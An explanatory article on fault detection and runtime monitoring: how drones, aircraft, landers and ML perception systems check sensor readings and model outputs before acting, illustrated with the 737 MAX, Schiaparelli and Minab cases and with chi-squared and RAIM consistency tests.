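# Checking sensors, inputs and model outputs before acting on them

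## From a sensor reading to an action, and where corruption enters

A trust check is a test that an automated system runs before it acts, to establish whether an input or output is fit to act on. Autopilots, factory inspection cameras, driver-assistance systems and software agents that look things up in databases all need such tests because they depend entirely on data, which can be wrong. Control engineers usually call this fault detection, while machine-learning researchers usually call it runtime monitoring. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on laser-based object detection for cars, gives introspection and integrity monitoring as further names for much the same thing.

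A signal is data that the system receives from a sensor, database, tool or user. The state estimate is the system's best guess at the condition of the world, computed from its signals. Corruption is any error in a signal or computation beyond ordinary noise, whether accidental or deliberate.

### One decision, followed through

One example is a drone that delivers parcels from a depot to private gardens. It measures its height with three instruments. A barometer converts air pressure into height above the depot. A laser rangefinder times the reflection of a light pulse from whatever is directly below. A satellite receiver gives height above a standard model of the Earth's shape. A camera takes ten pictures of the ground every second, and a neural network marks landing sites in them. Over the garden, the drone stops at 30 metres and, if all is well, descends at 2 metres a second.

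The garden is 20 metres higher than the depot, which is at 100 metres on the satellite scale. While the drone hovers over the garden, the laser correctly reads 30 metres, the barometer 50 and the satellite receiver 150.

A drone's decision to descend starts with its sensors, each of which turns a physical effect into a stream of timestamped numbers. A navigation filter then merges these streams into a state estimate. In PX4, an autopilot program for drones, the filter predicts the drone's movement from its motion sensors and corrects the prediction with the other readings. These readings arrive with different delays, so the filter buffers them and matches each one to the time it was measured. In the long run, the height estimate follows a single reference source, which outdoors is the satellite receiver by default. The filter also uses the satellite height to work out how far the barometer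 has drifted, so a false satellite height can spoil the correction applied to a working barometer.

Tuning determines how much weight the filter gives each sensor. According to *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a guide to the ArduPilot autopilot, a copter moves up and down with the barometer's noise if the filter gives that sensor too much weight. If the filter gives it too little, the copter's height wanders, and glitches in the satellite receiver's vertical speed disturb the height more, because reducing the weight on one sensor increases the weight on the others.

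The network processes the picture separately, in a step called inference. Its output here is a box around the landing mat and a confidence score. The controller, the program that commands the motors, combines the box with the height estimate and issues the action.

Not every machine has all these stages. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that many newer robots and vehicles act on learned representations (long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning) and often have no explicit position or speed that a monitor could test. The drone uses an older design that does have these explicit values, which makes it easier to check.

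Safety engineers have traditionally guarded the last step, the action. A rule might forbid the drone to fly less than two metres above a fence. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of runtime monitors, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that such rules often assume the state estimate is correct. If the estimated height is wrong, the drone can hit the fence while applying the rule correctly.

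### The forms that corruption takes

| Form | What happens to the signal | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No reading arrives. | The laser pulse strikes still water, no echo returns, and the rangefinder delivers nothing. |
| Stuck | The same value repeats whatever the world does. | The barometer goes on reading 50 m while the drone sinks towards the lawn. |
| Spike | A reading jumps far from the truth and comes back. | A raindrop close to the lens turns one laser reading of 30 m into 1 m. |
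| Drift | The error grows slowly. | A weather front lowers the air pressure, and the barometric height creeps upwards though the drone hovers. |
| Constant offset | Every reading is wrong by the same amount. | The ground crew enters the wrong reference pressure, and every barometric height comes out 8 m too high. |
| Stale | A true reading arrives too late. | A satellite height from two seconds ago passes for the current one; during the descent it is 4 m too high. |
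| Mislabelled | The value is right but its unit, name or source is wrong. | Software takes the satellite receiver's 150 m for height above the lawn. |
| Forged | Somebody fabricates the signal. | A transmitter behind the hedge imitates the satellites and produces a position of its owner's choosing. |

Forgery differs from the other kinds of corruption because the word describes where a signal comes from, not what it looks like. A forged signal can look like a drift, an offset, or the output of a receiver that is working properly.

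Much of the field takes its vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper separates wrong content from wrong timing and treats halts, in which a component's output freezes or stops, as their own class. It also describes systems designed to fail only in chosen ways, such as going silent instead of sending erratic messages. Silence is an attractive choice because a receiver can detect it with only a clock.

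A craft can detect that it has lost a sensor and still have nothing to replace it. ArduPilot's *Using GPS for Altitude Sensing* warns that a craft without a backup barometer can crash if it loses its main altitude sensor while holding height or flying itself.

Wrong values are harder to detect than missing ones. By default, PX4 runs one navigation filter and switches to a spare sensor when the current one drops out. According to its documentation, this protects against lost data but not against a sensor whose data are too inaccurate for the filter to compensate. An operator with enough computing power can run several filters side by side, each using a different pairing of motion sensor and compass, and have PX4 choose the one whose data agree best. This exposes stuck data, saturation and sudden changes in bias, but the documentation's examples do not include slow drift. If the satellite position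 is already wrong when the drone starts up, PX4 cannot detect the error because it has no earlier position to compare it with, so the operator has to notice it on the map.

### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failure, error and fault, which people use as synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

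Suppose that ice closes the barometer's air inlet while the drone hovers over the garden. The ice is a fault, but it is dormant at first because the trapped air has the same pressure as the air outside, and every number in the computer is still right. When the drone descends, the barometer keeps reading 50 metres, and that number is now an error in the navigation filter. The error may do no harm, because the filter may give more weight to the laser or the drone may climb back to 50 metres. A failure occurs if the controller relies on the wrong reading and the drone hits the lawn at full speed.

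Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the barometer alone, it has failed as soon as it delivers a wrong height. For the navigation filter, that failure is an external fault, and the filter's wrong estimate is in turn a fault for the controller. Through this chain, a trace of ice in a small component can damage the drone. A trust check is meant to catch the error before it reaches the motors, and does nothing about the ice itself. An error that has not yet been detected is called latent.

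### False alarms, misses and delay

A check can raise a false alarm by flagging a sound input, or it can miss a corrupted one. Ferreira and colleagues measure false alarms as the share of valid inputs that the monitor rejects, and misses as the share of invalid inputs that it accepts. Both rates depend on how "invalid" is defined.

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) gives an example from a Renault plant, where a network grades photographs of welds and a monitor flags photographs that are too dark, too bright or too blurred. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. It counted an alarm as correct if the image had a medium or heavy disturbance, whether or not the network had graded the weld wrongly. The monitor caught 99% of the images that were too dark, and 79% of its alarms for darkness were correct. For vertical motion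 blur, it caught 90% of the bad images, and 68% of its alarms were correct. Ferreira and colleagues argue for scoring monitors on whether they catch wrong predictions instead, since a network may handle an unusual image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. The scoring method matters a good deal when comparing published figures.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a corruption to the moment a check reports it. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, use the example of a car whose perception system handles ten frames a second. If the network stops detecting an obstacle, the car keeps driving until the monitor reports the loss, and past a certain delay even full braking comes too late. The drone's camera has the same frame rate, so a check that waits for five bad frames in a row takes about half a second,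 during which the descending drone drops 1 metre. PX4 stops using a satellite receiver after it has published nothing for two seconds, during which the drone drops 4 metres.

Even so, there are reasons to wait. Kaakai and Raffi argue that in a system with no single point of failure, one wrong prediction does not lead directly to disaster, and that the danger comes from errors that persist. They propose checks on three timescales: the present moment, a window of the recent past, and a short extrapolation into the future. An oscillating output, for example, can be detected only over several cycles. They measured only the checks on the present moment, so they support the longer windows by reasoning alone. That reasoning is reasonable for the drone, which takes fifteen seconds and some 150 pictures to descend from 30 metres, so one stray box should not matter. How long to wait, and which fallback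 the drone should use instead of descending, depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Where a check can sit

A picture is harder to check than a height reading. The network may miss the mat, mark one that does not exist, mistake a trampoline for a mat, or draw the box too large or too small. Cheng and colleagues list the same four kinds of mistake for road scenes and note that the true answer is not available while the system is running, which means that every check on the network is indirect.

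Ferreira and colleagues put networks trained to report their own uncertainty in their own category. They sort separate monitors by whether the monitor uses the model's input, internal activity or output. They add another category for methods that compare the model's answer with data from another sensor, such as a laser scanner or a second camera.

An input check examines the picture before the network runs. Simple image statistics reveal bad light, camera noise or water on the lens, but they are poor at detecting a sharp, well-lit picture of something new, such as a paddling pool where the mat should be. Because the check is independent of the network, a separate team can build it, but it cannot show which unusual pictures the network can handle.

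Each picture produces many intermediate numbers inside the network, the activations of the hidden layers. A monitor can store the activation patterns that occurred in training and flag a new pattern that differs too much from them. The argument for monitoring activations is that two networks trained on the same pictures can react differently to an unfamiliar one. Nobody has settled which layer to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best choice varies by dataset, and *TRIM* cites work on laser scans in which early layers were more informative than the last.

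Output checks usually take the least computation. A system can reject answers with low confidence scores, or flag a landing mat that appears and disappears from frame to frame. It can also run several networks and see whether they agree, though this takes several times the computation. Confidence scores can miss errors because a network can be wrong with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues report that score-based methods seem to do worse at finding mistakes than at finding strange inputs.

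Checks at these different places catch partly different errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried three checks on a task similar to the drone's, finding the runway in pictures from a landing approach. Before the network ran, one check tested whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach, and another tested whether the picture's brightness, saturation and similar properties resembled those of the training pictures. The third ran afterwards and tested the network's last internal layer. The network misread 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated pictures. Each check alone caught errors in 4.0% to 4.6% of all the pictures, and the three together caught errors in 9.7%, a little under half of the misread pictures. With no overlap they would have caught 12.7%, so the checks overlap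 only a little. They also rejected many pictures that the network had read correctly, amounting to 31.1% of the full set.

Artificial damage to the pictures changed the ranking. With the mildest level of random noise, the picture-statistics check rejected almost every picture, including the 68% that the network still read correctly, while the internal check caught only 3.9 of the 31.9 points of error. Yet with a medium level of blur like frosted glass, the picture-statistics check caught only 6.0 of 38.6 points. These monitors were deliberately simple, and Dario and colleagues judge the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. Still, the experiment makes it hard to defend a check at any one position as sufficient.

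A monitor that reads a model's internal activity may be no better at catching failures than one that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) scored monitors by the chance that a failed case gets a higher risk score than a sound one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For a network that draws lane maps, a monitor on internal activity scored 0.780 and a monitor on the output alone scored 0.825. For a network that plans the car's path, the internal monitor scored 0.868, against 0.924 for one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the internal data to the better monitor brought no statistically clear gain in either case. The second comparison looks circular, because the measure of failure derives from the same planned path, so Advani and colleagues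 repeated it with other measures, such as contact with the road's edge, and got the same result. Two driving networks do not settle the matter for all models, but they do shift the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to build the more complicated monitor.

### Five different questions

A check's position determines where it gets its data, but not what it is meant to find out. For the drone, at least five questions are worth checking, and answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, the forged satellite signal from behind the hedge is present, looks like any other satellite signal and may agree with everything around it.

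- Is the input there at all? A camera that has frozen can keep delivering its last good picture, sharp and well lit, with nothing new in it.
- Is the input coherent, that is, does it agree with physical limits, with its own recent past and with other readings? Statistical tests can put a number on the disagreement.
- Is it familiar? A garden under the first snow of the year may be unlike anything in the training pictures, which makes it an out-of-distribution input. The picture is still true.
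- Is the output informative? A network that marks every picture as clear for landing gives a steady and confident answer that has nothing to do with the garden. Such an output is degenerate.
- Did the machine carry out the computation correctly? A defective processor can turn sound readings into a wrong height without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults out of their tutorial on monitoring networks and refer them to the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262.

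## Why sound reasoning acts wrongly on false inputs

A designer might hope to leave out these checks and put the effort into a better controller. But a controller that never makes a mistake of its own can still choose a harmful action when its signals are false. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers can show that a controller is safe only on condition that its state estimate is close to the truth.
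2. The controller has no access to the world except through its signals.
3. Two situations that produce the same signals therefore receive the same action.
4. If the two situations call for different actions, one of them gets the wrong one.

A safety proof depends on a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose the drone must stay 2 metres above a fence and its height estimate can be off by up to half a metre. If the controller keeps the estimated clearance at 2.5 metres or more, engineers can prove that the true clearance never falls below 2. But if the ground crew enters the wrong reference pressure and the navigation filter follows the barometer, every height estimate might be 8 metres too high. An estimated clearance of 2.5 metres would then mean a position 5.5 metres below the top of the fence, and the drone would hit something before reaching it. The proof is still correct, but it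 covers only flights on which the estimate is off by half a metre or less.

Suppose a drone's laser rangefinder has failed and tall trees block the satellites, leaving only the barometer, which reads 50 metres. The drone is 30 metres above the garden if the reference pressure is right, but only 22 metres up if it is wrong. The controller descends at 2 metres a second and brakes when the barometer reads 22, which should be 2 metres above the grass. With the right setting, the drone reaches that height and brakes after 14 seconds, but with the wrong one it hits the ground after 11 seconds without braking. Until then the barometer gives the same readings in both cases, so the controller takes the same action. A memory of earlier readings or a map doesn't help, because their contents are also the same in both cases.

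Choosing partly by chance doesn't help the controller either. Suppose two situations produce the same signals and no action is acceptable in both. The controller then chooses each action with the same probability in both situations, so its probabilities of acting acceptably in one and in the other add up to at most 1. If it acts acceptably 99% of the time in one situation, it does so at most 1% of the time in the other, however much computing power it has.

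Often one action is acceptable whether the setting is right or wrong. The drone could descend at 2 metres a second for ten seconds and then slow to half a metre a second, which is gentle enough for it to touch down at any moment. If the setting is right, it would slow down 10 metres above the ground and land 20 seconds later, and if the setting is wrong, it would slow down at 2 metres and land 4 seconds later. This takes roughly twice as long as a normal landing. The designer also has to know beforehand how large the error could be, and slowing down is not an option for every machine.

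### Valid and sound arguments

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In everyday speech, "sound reasoning" usually means only valid reasoning. The drone's decision amounts to an argument: the garden is 30 metres below, 14 seconds at 2 metres a second cover 28 metres, so the drone can descend for 14 seconds. This argument is valid whichever pressure the crew entered, but it is sound only if they entered the right one. Code reviews, mathematical proofs and simulations with correct data test validity, but they can't test the premise about the height, because the drone gets that figure only during the flight.

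The drone could also hit the ground because of faulty reasoning, for example if a programmer's sign error makes the motors lose thrust when they should brake. Or its goal could be wrong. If the operator has set the controller to minimise only delivery time, the drone may hit the ground at full speed even though its height reading and calculation are correct. An investigator can identify a false input by rerunning the decision with the true values instead of the recorded readings. If the action is now right, the input was at fault, whereas a sign error or a wrong goal would still cause the crash in the rerun.

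Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, in effect applies the reverse test by keeping the information the same and asking whether a person would also have gone wrong. He cites a warning that a targeting system might see combatants misuse one civilian vehicle and then class all similar vehicles as targets. The observation would be correct, but no human analyst would draw that conclusion from it, so the fault would lie in the system.

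It is sometimes harder to tell bad information from a faulty system. One of Santoro's examples of bad information is a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed about two-thirds of the cases at Michigan Medicine, which Santoro blames on incomplete and inconsistently coded patient records. But some of the data were in fields that the model could not parse, and a doctor might well have been able to read them. By Santoro's own test, the system was at fault for that part of the failure.

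### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

False readings from a single sensor set off the events that led to each of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) described the causes and the redesign in its review of the aircraft.

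The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward, and near a stall they make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a reading from just one could activate MCAS.

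The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement, installed the day before the crash, and had an undetected bias of 21 degrees (Keneally, 2019, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*). MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could counter it with a trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which issued another command five seconds later. Each command started from the stabiliser's current position, and after several of them the crew could no longer compensate with the control column.

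If the angle had really been that high, pushing the nose down would have been the intended response. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error, and the redesigned software now compares them. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The Lion Air sensor's bias was nearly four times that limit. When the sensors differ by less, the software uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous result, which damps the effect of an oscillating reading. For example, if the readings are 3 and 7 degrees and the previous result was 4, it uses 4.

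The unit that passes on the sensor's readings already tested the circuit and labelled data "valid" if the wiring was intact. This was not enough, because a bent or miscalibrated sensor has intact wiring, and the FAA calls its output "valid erroneous" data. The cockpit displays also had an alert for when the two sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional gauge. A test on the ground can also catch a bias. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required one before the aircraft could fly again, in which a fixture holds the sensor's vane at a set position while the mechanic checks the reading.

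The same Lion Air aircraft had faulty angle data on its previous flight too, but that crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed at their destination, so the false reading alone does not explain the crash. The Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists contributing factors that include wrong assumptions in the original safety case about how crews would respond to malfunctions (list reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). Because of those assumptions, reliance on one sensor had seemed appropriate and had met all certification requirements. Boeing's redesign also limits MCAS to a single command each time the angle becomes high, so an undetected false reading can now do much less damage.

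### A negative altitude above Mars

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli test lander in October 2016. About three minutes after entering the Martian atmosphere, the lander opened its parachute and began to rotate unexpectedly fast. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the rotation exceeded the range of the motion sensor, a condition called saturation. A saturated sensor outputs its maximum value however much faster the lander is actually rotating. An ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016) explains that the saturation lasted about one second, which was longer than expected. The sensor was apparently not broken, since Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the rotation it detected was real.

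The lander's computer used the rotation readings to work out which way the craft was pointing, and the result was badly wrong. The radar altimeter worked correctly, but a radar measures distance along its beam. To convert this to height, the computer has to multiply it by the cosine of the beam's tilt from the vertical. The cosine is negative for tilts of more than 90 degrees. For example, a correct distance of 4,000 metres with a mistaken tilt of 100 degrees gives a height of minus 695 metres.

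Schiaparelli's computer calculated that the lander was below ground level. It released the parachute early, fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30 and switched on the systems meant for use after landing. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h. According to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*, the thrusters were set to shut down when the lander's potential energy, which depends on its altitude, was below a positive threshold. The negative altitude gave a negative energy, so the condition was met at once. The rule was reasonable for any altitude the lander could really have had.

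Engineers could reproduce the whole sequence by simulating the control system's response to the false data, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*. This supports the view that the control system worked as programmed.

One line of code would have caught the error, since a craft that is still falling cannot be below the ground. Detecting the error would not have been enough to land safely, because the lander couldn't stop in mid-air while its computer looked for a better estimate. But it still had a correct radar distance, which might have served as a rough height while the lander hung from its parachute. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that investigators believed the lander could still have landed safely if other checks had been in place. The space journalist Leonard David lists root causes from their findings, including inadequate handling of the saturation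 and an insufficient approach to detecting and recovering from failures.

### A stale record in Minab

Signals can also come from a database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The US military still had the site on record as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The land had once been part of a Guard compound, but satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

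The evidence for this comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, and the US has not publicly accepted responsibility. However, the Los Angeles Times reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission has concluded that the US did not take every feasible step to confirm it was aiming at a military target.

The record had once been true but was about nine years out of date, the same kind of error as the drone's satellite height reading, which was two seconds late. A simple check would store the date each record was last reviewed and block any strike based on a record with an old review date until somebody has compared it with a recent image.

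Santoro argues that a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. That is plausible for someone who saw only the database, but less convincing for the military as a whole, because an analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That seems inconsistent with the 2018 image, unless nobody recognised the building as a school.

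Accounts differ on whether a check for outdated data existed. Officials told Bloomberg, in an investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, that some staff relied too heavily on the AI in Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag stale information. The software combines more than 150 data inputs. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites a CNN report that the targeting systems did carry warnings about outdated Iranian records, and that commanders approved some strikes anyway to save time. Staff may have counted on a check that Maven did not perform, commanders may have overridden a check that worked, or both may have happened with different systems or different people.

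Haste may have mattered more than either. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes. The command in charge had also cut its civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether reviewers would have raised concerns. The Pentagon's report might establish what role AI played, but officials intend to withhold it until after the US midterm elections in November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

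### Would a good reasoner doubt its sensors?

A really good reasoner would not have trusted these signals, because it would have considered that the sensor might be broken or the record out of date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows how to do this. The important step is to include "the sensor is faulty" among the possible explanations.

Suppose an airliner is climbing normally when its only angle-of-attack sensor reports a dangerously high angle. The numbers below are invented and leave out the very rare case in which the angle is too high and the sensor is also faulty.

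| Explanation | Probability before the reading | Chance of a high reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle normal, sensor working | 0.99989 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Angle too high, sensor working | 0.00001 | practically 1 | 0.00001 |
| Angle normal, sensor faulty | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation after the reading is its product divided by the sum of all the products. For a faulty sensor this is 0.00003 / 0.00004, or 75%. If the designer leaves out the last row, the same reading makes a dangerous angle practically certain. An explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so a system without a sensor-fault hypothesis can never infer that its sensor is faulty.

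Still, a 75% chance of a fault leaves a one-in-four chance that the aircraft is about to stall. Even a thousand more high readings from the same sensor won't change those odds, because a miscalibrated sensor would keep reading high, and so would a working one if the angle really is high.

A second sensor changes these odds. If it shows a normal angle, the danger can be real only if the second sensor is faulty, a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the odds that the first sensor is at fault rise to about 30,000 to 1. If both sensors read high, the odds are about 11,000 to 1 that the danger is real, as long as no single cause, such as ice, has affected both.

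Even the 75% depends on outside evidence about how often such sensors fail and how often airliners come close to stalling during a climb. One sensor's readings can't supply either figure. On Schiaparelli, the outside evidence could have come from physics, since a lander that is still falling can't be below the ground.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of someone who doubted a sensor in time. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He said in later interviews that he expected a first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not trust the new warning system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, and the usual explanation is that the satellites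 had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov's reasoning has the same structure as the calculation above. Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 100 chance of starting with only five missiles, and a malfunction has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a report of five. The report then makes a malfunction ten times more likely, relative to an attack, than it was before. A malfunction still isn't certain, and Petrov later described his decision as at best an even bet.

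The count of five missiles came from the satellites Petrov doubted, but the radar data and his idea of what a first strike would look like did not. If sunlight had caused the satellites to report five hundred missiles, that idea would have supported a real attack, leaving only his distrust of a new system and the lack of radar confirmation as reasons for doubt. If the radars had also shown false missiles, very little in the command centre would have distinguished the false alarm from a real attack.

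## Coherence: checking readings against physics and against each other

Petrov compared the satellite report with the ground radar and with his idea of what a first strike would look like. An automated system can make similar comparisons, but its designers must decide beforehand what to compare and how much disagreement to allow. Coherence checks range from a line of code that tests a single reading to checks that need a model of how the whole craft moves.

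### Checks on one sensor

A receiver can reject a message without considering its value, for example because the message has the wrong length, names an unknown sensor or has an old timestamp. The timestamp check would catch the drone's two-second-old satellite height, provided the timestamp records when the satellite receiver measured the height, not when the message arrived.

Many airliner instruments send their readings in 32-bit messages, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Eight bits identify the quantity, up to 19 hold its value and two give its status. The sender sets the last bit, called the parity bit, so that the message contains an odd number of ones, and the receiver discards any message with an even number. This catches a single flipped bit but misses two, because the number of ones is then still odd.

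A range check compares a value with limits that the true value should never exceed. One type of Airbus air data unit marks airspeed as invalid outside 0 to 450 knots, and angle of attack as invalid outside −40 to +90 degrees. Such wide limits catch only gross errors. Narrower limits would catch more, but they might also reject a true reading in an emergency, when it is most needed.

A rate check limits how fast a reading may change. If a raindrop makes the drone's laser reading jump from 30 metres to 1 metre within a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 290 metres a second, while the drone descends at 2. The limit has to be well above 2, though, because the readings are noisy. If each reading has a standard deviation of 1 metre, about two-thirds of readings fall within 1 metre of the truth and all but one in a thousand within 3.3 metres. The difference between two such readings has a standard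 deviation of 1.4 metres, so the check has to allow jumps of nearly 5 metres. A large jump can also be real, as when the drone drifts from above the lawn to above the roof of the house and the distance to the surface below changes at once.

Some systems use a rate limiter, which passes on a fast change in small steps instead of rejecting it. A short spike then has little effect, but a lasting error eventually gets through in full.

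A stuck-value check counts identical readings in a row. If the drone's barometer reports height to the nearest 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the chance of five identical readings in a row is about one in a million, so five are good evidence of a fault. The check is much weaker for a sensor that rounds to whole metres. It also fails for the barometer with ice in its air inlet, because noise from the electronics keeps the reading flickering around 50 metres. To catch that fault, the system has to detect that the drone has been descending for several seconds and the barometer reading hasn't fallen.

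### Comparing two sensors, or three

The drone's three height sensors measure from different levels, so the software first converts them to height above the depot. It adds 20 metres to the laser reading, because the garden is that much higher, and subtracts 100 from the satellite height. Suppose the laser now gives 50.2 metres, the satellite receiver 49.9 and the barometer 58.0, because the crew entered the wrong reference pressure. (A mistake in the map that supplied the 20 metres would look just like a faulty laser.)

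With only the laser and the barometer, the software would find a difference of 7.8 metres. Two working sensors with this much noise differ by more than 4.7 metres only once in a thousand comparisons, so either the laser or the barometer is almost certainly wrong, but the software can't tell which from the difference alone. The system has to either ignore both, as Boeing's redesigned MCAS does when its two sensors disagree, or find an action that is safe whichever sensor is right.

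A third sensor makes it possible to vote, usually by taking the median, or middle value, which here is 50.2 metres. If the barometer read 580 metres instead of 58, the median would still be 50.2, but the average would rise to 226.7. One faulty sensor can never move the median outside the range of the two good ones, but two sensors with the same fault will outvote the correct one.

### Residuals and the chi-squared test

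The median gives a usable height but not a verdict on whether the barometer is faulty or just noisy. The chi-squared test does, by comparing the total disagreement with what noise alone would produce. It goes like this:

1. Average the readings: (50.2 + 49.9 + 58.0) / 3 = 52.7 metres.
2. Subtract the average from each reading to get the residuals: −2.5, −2.8 and +5.3.
3. Divide each residual by the sensor's standard deviation, here 1 metre, and square it: 6.25, 7.84 and 28.09.
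4. Add the squares: 42.2.
5. Compare the sum with a limit.

The limit depends on the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. Here there are three readings and one unknown, the height, which leaves two degrees of freedom. In that case, the probability that noise alone pushes the sum above a value x is e^(−x/2). For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the designer solves e^(−x/2) = 0.001, which gives x = 13.8. The drone's sum of 42.2 is about three times this limit, and noise alone would produce a sum that large less than once in a billion tests.

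To find the faulty reading, the software leaves out one reading at a time and repeats the test on the other two. Each repeat has one degree of freedom, so the 0.1% limit is 10.8.

| Reading left out | Sum for the other two | Below 10.8? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, 50.2 m | 32.8 | No |
| Satellite, 49.9 m | 30.4 | No |
| Barometer, 58.0 m | 0.045 | Yes |

Only dropping the barometer restores agreement, and the height estimate falls from 52.7 to 50.05 metres.

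Ignoring noise, the test misses an offset in one of the three sensors unless it exceeds about 4.6 metres, the point at which the sum reaches 13.8. A missed offset can shift the average by up to a metre and a half. Lowering the limit would catch smaller offsets but cause more false alarms. The false alarm rate is only 0.1% per test, but the drone runs many tests in one landing. If it runs ten a second during a fifteen-second descent, and the noise is independent from one test to the next, a drone that gives up at the first alarm has a 14% chance of abandoning a sound landing.

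The result also depends on knowing how noisy the sensors are. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, note that noise levels vary with calibration and over time, and that manufacturers often publish only average values, if any. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 metres instead of 1, the false-alarm rate of the test above rises from 0.1% to 4.6%.

### The same test on satellites

Satellite receivers use this method to check their own position, under the name receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver measures its distance from each satellite and uses these distances to solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites are enough to calculate a position, but four unknowns can always be made to fit four distances exactly, so the residuals are zero even if one distance is wrong by a kilometre.

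A fifth satellite gives the receiver one spare measurement, so it can detect that something is wrong. It can't identify the faulty satellite, because the remaining four fit perfectly whichever one it leaves out. With six satellites it can, because every group of five still has a spare measurement to test. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) gives these numbers for a single satellite system such as GPS. A barometric height can replace one satellite.

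Joerger and Pervan set the alarm limit from the rate of false alarms that an aircraft can tolerate on its approach. They can't do the same for misses, because nobody knows how large a satellite's next fault will be, so they calculate the worst case. A huge fault sets off the alarm and a tiny one does no harm, so the worst fault is in between, where a dangerous position error without an alarm is most likely. If the chance of that is small enough, the receiver is safe against a fault of any size.

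Excluding a satellite lets the aircraft continue its approach instead of breaking it off, but it adds the risk that the receiver excludes the wrong one. This mistake has two parts, which *Optimal Fault Detection and Exclusion Applied in GNSS Positioning* calls masking, when the faulty distance passes as good, and swamping, when a good one looks faulty. A receiver in Chicago gets about five to ten signals from any one system and 25 to 35 from the American, Russian, European and Chinese systems together. The extra signals give it far more to compare, but they also mean more satellites that can fail, and hence more alarms. Joerger and Pervan therefore think aircraft that use all four systems will probably need exclusion.

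### Predicting the next reading

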